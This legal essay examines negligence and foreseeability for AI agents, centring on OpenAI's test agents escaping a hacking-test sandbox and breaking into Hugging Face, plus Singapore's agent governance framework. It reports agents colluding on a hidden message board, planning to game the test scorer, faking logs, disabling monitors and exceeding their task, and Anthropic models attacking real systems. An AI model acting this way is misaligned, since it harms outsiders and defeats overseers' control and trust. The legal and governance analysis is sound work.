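In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Unlike Scott Shambaugh, Hugging Face learned within days whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both can be right, because a defendant can be liable in negligence for harm it did not intend and did not predict in detail. Much therefore depends on how specifically the law requires the harm to have been foreseeable.

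### The test and the break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by breaking into a target program and retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through a service inside OpenAI, and they escaped the sandbox by exploiting weaknesses in that service.

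OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never planned to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

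Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

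The agents identified the attack as outside their task in their written reasoning. METR admits that its account of that reasoning is weakened by its heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so its findings provide little evidence about whether the company took reasonable care.

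### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI's own chronology is more useful on that point.

| Dates in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving messages for one another; one used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
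| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package service | Traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in public data | Did not notice |
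| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–21 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert on July 19, found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and announced it on July 21 |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials and four private code repositories, and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. Hugging Face lost confidential material and the time its staff spent on repairs. Nobody was hurt, which affects what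 the company could claim in negligence.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says its own alert came first. The accounts are closer than they seem, because the July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and the company connected it to the attack only after contacting Hugging Face the next day. On either account, the break-in had been over for about six days by then.

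OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. That may explain the mistake, but it is a weak legal excuse because courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, and OpenAI's staff had linked the message board to ExploitGym on June 27.

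### The demand to preserve evidence

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to keep everything relating to the attack, the research model, its internal investigation and any earlier break-ins by its agents. The letter also covered notes that agents had left for later agents, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. If staff had asked for closer monitoring and managers had refused, those records would be some of the best evidence of carelessness.

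In the letter, the attorneys general warned of sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or failing to keep evidence that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. Depending on the circumstances, a judge may fine the party or tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to it. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful activity.

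In this case, keeping the logs may not be enough. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the log, which showed one command while the agent ran another. The examples it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI and METR may be describing different records. A court would want to know which logs the agents could alter. Yao's proposed duty to keep tamper-evident logs looks more necessary when the agent may tamper with them.

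The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all tests of this kind until it could show that it runs them in a controlled way. A pause is reasonable, but a long one would leave developers knowing less about what their models can do when they release them to the public.

### California's claims

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight", and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company assured the public that these tests were under strict control and constant oversight.

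Neither of the state's claims is for negligence. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can rely on differences between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

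The second claim is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, such as polluting a river. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. This is far from a traditional nuisance like pollution, but California courts have accepted less traditional ones. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. The companies' knowledge mattered in that case, which may be why California's complaint emphasizes the warnings so heavily.

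The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every Californian misled by a safety promise, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases.

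OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point might help show that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but in a negligence case it would also suggest that the danger was well known. Following industry practice is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugs at fault for lacking working radios that would have received storm warnings, although most tugs did not carry radios.

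Hugging Face would have to bring its own negligence case to recover its losses, and prove that the harm was foreseeable. A victory for California would not establish what care OpenAI owed Hugging Face, and the penalties would not go to Hugging Face.

### How much must a defendant foresee?

English and Scottish courts distinguish between foreseeing that some harm would occur, foreseeing what type of harm it would be, and foreseeing how it would happen. The standard illustration is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent surrounded by lit paraffin lamps while they took a tea break. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent to explore. The lamp fell down the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned.

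The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected the explosion. The House of Lords reversed them, reasoning that children playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn themselves and that the explosion was only an unexpected way for him to be burned.

| What was foreseeable? | *Hughes* | Hugging Face | Does a claim normally need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | A child might get hurt | An outsider might suffer some loss | Yes, but it is rarely enough |
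| Type of harm | Burns from a lamp | A break-in to an outsider's computers | Yes |
| Manner of harm | Vapour explodes in a manhole | Isolated agents set up a message board and organise a joint attack | No |

On this approach, OpenAI's position is weak. It was testing how well its models could break into computers, and its report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks the sandbox was meant to control, so it can hardly claim not to have foreseen this type of harm. OpenAI can point out that the agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses in the package service, but ExploitGym tests the skill of exploiting software weaknesses, and agents had already found an unknown one in the same service in June.

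The way the agents carried out the attack surprised even experts. One of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that press reports of agents "leaving notes" had sounded like a garbled account of something more ordinary, but the investigators found large teams of agents working together. In *Hughes*, the court held the Post Office liable even though the accident had happened in a surprising way.

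The distinction is less firm than the table suggests, because a judge can usually describe the same event more broadly or more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided soon after *Hughes*, a worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash might have burned someone, but none did. A minute or two later, an unforeseen chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. He lost his case because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash. It is hard to see why "burns" was the right description for the boy in Edinburgh but not for him.

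American courts may also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to this particular claimant. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected its guard's act to endanger her. Harm to Hugging Face was easier to foresee, because it hosts the kind of test material that agents were looking for, and OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face users' credentials in May.

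### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous agent will do. He answers that developers chose to make agents unpredictable. Engineers decide which parts of a problem to specify, and he calls these decisions abstraction choices. For example, a developer that trains a model by reinforcement learning specifies a reward and lets the model find its own way to earn it. The developer gets a more capable model but gives up the ability to predict how it will handle each situation. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let the developer use that loss of control as a defence.

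He anticipates the objection that such complex systems are inherently opaque, and answers that developers could have used more transparent models, such as decision trees, but chose accuracy instead. I find this unconvincing for the agents in this case, because nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can do what they do. The developers' realistic choices were whether to build such an agent and how much freedom to give it.

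A narrower version of his argument fits OpenAI well. The company trained the research model to persist. It later found that training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. It also gave the agents impossible tasks, long working budgets and no filters. OpenAI did not intend all of these conditions and discovered some only afterwards. But each can be traced to how the company trained or tested the model, so a court could examine them without deciding whether neural networks are inherently unpredictable.

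Abungu's legal proposal concerns the stage at which foreseeability can end a case. American courts may consider it three times. A judge may ask whether harm was foreseeable enough to create a duty of care. If the case goes to trial, a jury usually considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from the defendant's conduct.

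States differ most on duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong reasons against one, and Abungu would accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as threats to national security. New York looks closely at the facts, an approach he wants to change more than any other.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts examine the facts closely, the developer could argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated this particular error, and a judge might end the case before it reached a jury. Abungu proposes that courts instead recognise a broad category that covers any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent the defendant developed.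 (An agent is misaligned when it pursues something its developers did not intend.) The patient's family would then get past the duty stage but would still have to prove carelessness.

Other scholars reach similar conclusions through different reasoning. According to Abungu, the American law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts should hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Weil uses this test to decide whether the harm was too remote. Herbosch would accept a claim if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

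None of this would help Hugging Face much if courts followed Abungu strictly. He limits his proposal to personal injury, because the law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their finances. Hugging Face lost data and staff time, so it would have to rely on existing rules, which limit claims for purely financial loss. Those limits would also hinder PocketOS's customers.

### Is there any limit left?

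If a developer can foresee that its agent will do something unforeseen, then every harm is in a sense foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing. Abungu discusses a related objection by the American legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. They argue that demanding care against injuries nobody can foresee is unreasonable, and also pointless, because a person cannot take precautions against an unknown danger.

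Abungu replies that his proposal moves foreseeability to the later stages of a case rather than abolishing it. He adds that a broad duty would help injured people get a hearing and might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. His reply answers the charge that developers would be liable for everything, but his category of misuse, misalignment and malfunction covers almost every way an agent could injure someone, so juries would have to set nearly all the limits on liability. He notes that a claim can fail at the last stage if the injury came about through "an unexpected chain of events". A developer would argue this about an agent, so a family whose claim survived the duty stage could still lose to the same argument two years later.

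A better limit is to ask what danger made the defendant's conduct careless, and whether the harm falls within that danger. Many American courts already approach remoteness this way. Running hacking tests in an insecure sandbox is careless because agents may break into other people's computers. If they do, the harm falls within that danger, whatever route they take. If a Hugging Face engineer had crashed her car on the way to deal with the attack, the crash would fall outside that danger, even though the attack was a cause. "Something might go wrong" fails this test because it does not identify a danger or a precaution against it.

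Some harms would still go uncompensated because no reasonable developer would have had reason to guard against what the agent did. If a legislature wants developers to pay for those harms too, it can impose strict liability, which would be more honest than interpreting "foreseeable" so broadly that it covers everything.

### Anthropic's models and the false simulation

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings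 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents.

Anthropic's agents seem to have behaved better than OpenAI's, because they had been given a false reason to think the attacks were harmless, whereas OpenAI's agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. But negligence depends on what the company did, and there Anthropic may have the weaker defence. Suppose a builder tells a demolition crew that a house is empty without checking, and the crew ignores voices from inside. The crew behaved badly, but the builder was still wrong not to check, however the crew reasoned.

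Similarly, Anthropic did not have to predict any unusual behaviour. If a tester tells a capable model to attack a system that turns out to be real, a real attack is likely. Checking the network connection before each test would probably have taken little effort, and it would have guarded against an ordinary human mistake. OpenAI's problem was harder because its agents kept finding new ways out.

### After the first surprise

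Earlier accidents can turn a remote possibility into a risk that a reasonable person would act on. Two English cricket cases illustrate this. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls came over the fence several times a season and damaged neighbours' houses, and most of the judges found the club negligent. Both clubs could foresee that a ball might escape, but this was more likely in *Miller*.

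In April 2026, OpenAI might have tried to argue that the risk from its agents was as small as the risk from the ball in *Bolton*. But by July 7, when it resumed the tests, its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. Outsiders had also published warnings. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

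The next developer will find it even harder to claim that its agents' behaviour came as a surprise. On November 12, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that agents tried to hack a university library, gained access to an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These allegations may be wrong in places, but a company that reads them has reason to check whether its own agents could do the same.

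These incidents give only limited notice of future harm. A string of break-ins during hacking tests makes another such break-in foreseeable for any AI developer, but it does little to help a dentist foresee that a booking agent might misplace an appointment. Courts also judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, and a small firm that builds on someone else's model may not have seen reports that a large laboratory would be careless to miss.

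Publishing an incident warns a company's rivals of a danger, but it also creates evidence that the company knew about it, which gives companies a reason to stay quiet. METR writes that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Silence gives a company only limited protection, since lawyers can obtain internal records and courts ask what the company should have known, but it prevents other developers from learning about the danger. Mandatory incident reporting, which California's SB 53 imposes in some cases, reduces the advantage of staying quiet.

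### What a careful tester should monitor

OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor the reasoning and actions of agents during training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the precaution was feasible in principle. OpenAI had also been monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents before the attack. That earlier practice is better evidence against the company than the new system, because California courts, like federal courts, generally don't allow safety measures added after an incident to be used as proof of negligence.

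The cost of monitoring seems modest relative to the danger. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to study some 1,300 very long transcripts, or roughly $300 each. Looking for a few danger signs while a test runs should cost much less than reconstructing a conspiracy afterwards. Under Learned Hand's formula, running tens of thousands of agents with hacking skills and no filters would be hard to justify without such monitoring.

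However, OpenAI's staff did receive an alert on June 27. They investigated, found the message board and let the test continue. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who mostly failed to read their 97 emails, they read the warning but misjudged it. A claimant would therefore have to prove both that OpenAI should have had better monitoring and that this monitoring would have led someone to stop the agents.

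OpenAI's new procedure partly deals with this by expecting staff to pause a test if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being notified. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. A total of one hour would have been too slow for Knight, whose losses took only 45 minutes, but fast enough here. More than 11 hours passed between when the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and when they first ran a command on one of them.

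The agents also must not be able to interfere with the monitoring. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor that reads only the agent's own log has a similar weakness if the agent can fake the log. A separate record of network traffic, kept on a system the agents cannot access, would be harder to defeat.

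Resuming the tests on July 7 looks to me like the most serious lapse, though a court with all the evidence might disagree. Two days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in the test had taken over the package service. It closed the routes it knew about and started again. Just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, the agents were back on the internet. After an escape, a careful tester would assume the agents might find another way out, and would cut off every connection they did not need or have someone watch the first runs continuously. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment.

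## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the force of voluntary codes

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, announced a guide for companies that use AI agents. The guide was launched in Davos on January 22, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A longer version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed in May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies, some of which describe how they run their own agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can therefore consider the framework's recommendations.

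### Sorting tasks before the agent starts

The framework's first part is about limiting risk in advance. IMDA tells companies to consider how much harm an agent's mistake could do and how likely a mistake is. An agent that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can change it, and an agent that plans every step itself is more likely to go wrong than one that follows a fixed procedure. Some tasks are better suited to ordinary software than to an agent.

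Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, applied this approach to its own IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by the harm an error would cause, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check every step. The agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as forgotten passwords, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between two systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which involve security settings or releases to live systems. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the requests the agent handled alone.

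These scores depend on someone anticipating what could go wrong. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, yet criminals often pose as employees to obtain them. The company can change the password again, but it can't get back whatever the intruder copied in the meantime.

### Checking the people who approve

In the part on accountability, IMDA asks companies to name who is responsible for each stage of an agent's life cycle and to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also suggests monitoring the approvers. A company can record how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. Very quick responses and very few rejections may mean that the approvers are not reading the requests.

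Someone then has to interpret these figures. Suppose an engineer receives 200 requests in a day and rejects one. Either the agent is excellent or the engineer has stopped paying attention. If earlier tests found that the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, about six of the requests were probably wrong, and the engineer missed at least five. The manager's best response may be to send the engineer fewer requests. Tencent's coding assistant reads files without asking, asks before it edits them, and explains complicated commands in plain language. Permission to edit lapses at the end of each session.

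IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action if no approver is available. A company that follows this advice needs a deputy for every approver who goes on leave. Otherwise work stops, and staff have a reason to switch off the control.

### Limits in the software

IMDA prefers technical controls that software enforces over instructions in a prompt. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and how much it can pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms and records the attempt in a tamper-proof log. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so the agent cannot leak them.

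The protection therefore depends on how carefully the director does this job each month. Terminal 3 sets the payment ceiling at total base salaries plus a margin. If salaries come to $500,000 and the director allows a 10 per cent margin, the agent could overpay by up to $50,000 without exceeding the ceiling.

IMDA also recommends testing agents repeatedly on whole tasks and reviewing them again when the underlying model changes. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard as a person would. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need. The log of its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have missed the unnecessary details. In October, the government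 released a starter kit for testing agents, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*.

### What users have to do

In the last part of the framework, IMDA asks companies to tell users what an agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet explaining that the agent can summarise candidates' profiles but cannot make hiring decisions. A company can write a factsheet once, but it needs someone at the contact point every day to read complaints, with the power to correct what the agent did.

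Employees who work alongside agents also need to keep their own skills. A payroll clerk who never prepares a payroll by hand may be unable to do so when the agent fails.

IMDA goes too far in suggesting that a company might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides. Users who did so would gain little from the agent, and the company could blame those who didn't, much as the blame in Tempe fell on the safety driver.

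### Can someone always answer for it?

IMDA assumes that some person or organisation must remain answerable for whatever an agent does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged that assumption in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and roughly predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while it operates, such as a lift controller that adjusts to the traffic in its building. If there is an accident, the makers did not write the rule the machine was following, and the owner may be unable to discover that rule. It seems unjust to blame either of them, so Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

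Today's agents differ a little from his examples because the underlying model usually stays the same between updates. But the difficulty remains, because the model's developers did not write its rules one by one either.

Under the framework, people are in effect still responsible for their earlier choices. A company that cannot predict its agent can still decide whether to use it, what it can access and who monitors it. This is a good solution when one of those choices was careless. If everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did harm, there may be nobody to blame, as in many ordinary accidents. Strict liability can still compensate the victims, so Matthias's gap is a bigger problem for moral blame than for compensation.

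### Authority and the ability to supervise

Another premise is that an agent should have no more authority than people can supervise. Dayos applied it when it asked whether a person could realistically check each step. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) explain why putting a person next to a stop button is not enough. Writing during a debate about autonomous weapons, they set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

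The tracing condition fits IMDA's advice that approvers need enough expertise to judge what they approve, but the tracking condition fits the framework less well. A ceiling on payroll payments blocks large correct payments as well as large mistaken ones, so it limits damage without making the agent respond to reasons. This may help a court, which can establish whether a ceiling existed far more easily than whether software responded to the right reasons.

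Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents at all, which is a harder problem for the framework because IMDA sets no upper limit on autonomy. In its least restrictive arrangement, the agent completes its task without any approval and people may audit the result afterwards. Stability Solutions, one of the companies featured in the framework, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives its internal system access to as much company information as possible. Such broad access is hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice to give each agent only the access it needs.

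A defender of the framework could reply that when agents act too fast for anyone to watch, people can supervise them by setting limits beforehand. Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners proposed this in July. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), their checkpoints would verify a proposed action against the agent's mandate and record it before the agent acts. This addresses speed only for the kinds of action the mandate covers. The hardest case is an agent that writes and runs new code, the kind of agent Mitchell and colleagues would rule out. IMDA recommends running such code in an isolated environment, but OpenAI's agents escaped from one.

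### People who never agreed to the risk

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cybersecurity and intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

IMDA does treat such people's interests as relevant, since its list of risks includes unfair decisions and disruption to other organisations' systems. But the company itself decides, once it has taken precautions, whether the remaining risk is "tolerable", and much of that risk may fall on people it never consulted. Learned Hand's formula is stricter because it counts outsiders' losses in full, however tolerable the company finds them.

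### How advice becomes evidence

In a negligence claim, a published code is convenient evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The claimant can use it to show that by a certain date people in the industry knew about a danger, had a precaution against it and considered the precaution practical. The defendant can answer that it took an equally good precaution, or that the code's advice did not suit a business of its size.

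English courts already use technical standards this way. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man fell from a hotel balcony whose railing was lower than British Standards recommended. The Court of Appeal treated the recommendation as strong evidence of what was reasonably safe, although the standards had no legal force. The Highway Code has a firmer status because the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets either side rely on it in court, although breaking one of its rules is not in itself an offence. No similar statute covers Singapore's framework, so a judge would have to decide how much weight to give it.

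The framework's wording may reduce that weight, because IMDA repeatedly says organisations "should consider" a measure. A company that considered an approval step and rejected it for recorded reasons has arguably followed the advice.

Singapore may adopt firmer rules. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is considering stronger protection for high-risk uses. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) gives the ministry's position in October.

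### What everyone else does

A defendant may also argue that it was no less careful than the rest of its industry. The usual answer is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that had no working radios and lost two barges in a gale in March 1928. Other tugs had picked up the forecasts and taken shelter. Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He did not need that principle to decide the case, because some tugs did have working radios. The owners therefore had no settled custom to rely on, and Hand could say that the more careful ones were right.

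English law gives professionals more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use these drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently, and the jury found for the hospital. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge can reject such an opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

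The developer of an agent that caused harm would much prefer the *Bolam* test to *The T.J. Hooper*, because it could call as witnesses engineers who also leave out approval steps and argue that they form a responsible body of opinion. But the test works best for an established profession whose practices other experts can examine, and companies have built agents like these for only a few years. *Bolam* is therefore more likely to help a doctor who relies on a medical agent than the company that built it.

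The defendant's own policies can also become evidence. If a company writes, as Dayos has, that its agent never releases code to live systems, and one day the agent does, the policy would show that the company knew about the danger and considered the precaution practical, but it would not settle the case. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section relied on the store's safety manual. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had invited the jury to treat the manual as the legal standard. A company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage that. Having no written policy is poor protection, because a claimant can point to its absence.

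### Australian and American guidance

Government codes can differ in their advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with help from agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends more caution than Singapore's framework.

| Question | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks can an agent do? | Those whose remaining risk the organisation finds tolerable | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
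| What can it reach? | The minimum it needs for the task | The same minimum, and never broad or unrestricted access |
| Who decides which actions need approval? | The organisation, though users may add limits of their own | The system's designers or operators, never the agent |
| Who can alter the logs? | Nobody can delete records of failures | The agent has no write access, and a person must approve any deletion |

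Terminal 3's payroll agent would meet Singapore's framework but not the Australian-led guidance, because payroll involves sensitive data and large payments. After a serious error, the claimant could cite the guidance and the defendant the framework. Under *Bolam*, the defendant might win because respectable opinion was divided, whereas under *The T.J. Hooper* the court would decide for itself what reasonable care required. The defendant could also argue that few organisations follow the stricter advice, citing the Australian Signals Directorate's own observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

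NIST, the American standards institute, began with the technical groundwork. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards and open protocols, which are shared rules for how agents communicate. The news site ExecutiveGov lists research on agents' security and identity as another priority, and reported at the launch that guidance would come later. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also published a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions, and planned sessions to hear from the finance, health and education sectors. These projects do not give deployers a list of daily tasks, but a common way to identify agents would help people like Scott Shambaugh.

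### What developers disclose

A deployer cannot follow much of this advice without information from its suppliers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by December 31, 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could act with little supervision, needed no programming skill, and either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. They recorded 45 items of information for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents.

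| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Published scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its underlying model | 4 |

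Eight of the 45 items concerned safety. That makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The share of entries with no public information was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight items, while Manus and Moonshot AI each had information on one.

A developer with an empty entry may have run tests but kept the results private or shown them only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent responded and only four sent substantive comments. The figures are a year old, and smaller developers may behave differently.

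In court, both sides could use these numbers. A developer that published no safety results could say it did what most of its rivals did, and the claimant could reply that some developers did publish, just as some tugs had radios. The figures on stop controls are more useful to a claimant, because a developer is negligent for failing to run a test, not for failing to publish the results. Twenty agents had a documented way to stop them, and four had none even though they could act on their own. If an agent without a stop control did harm that a user had tried to prevent, its developer would struggle to argue that such a control was impractical.

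Better disclosure would not solve every problem. Staufer and colleagues describe how customers of HubSpot, a business software company, set up their own agents on its platform. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If one of these agents does harm, there may be no single person with the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires.

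## The EU's rules on human oversight, logs and defective products

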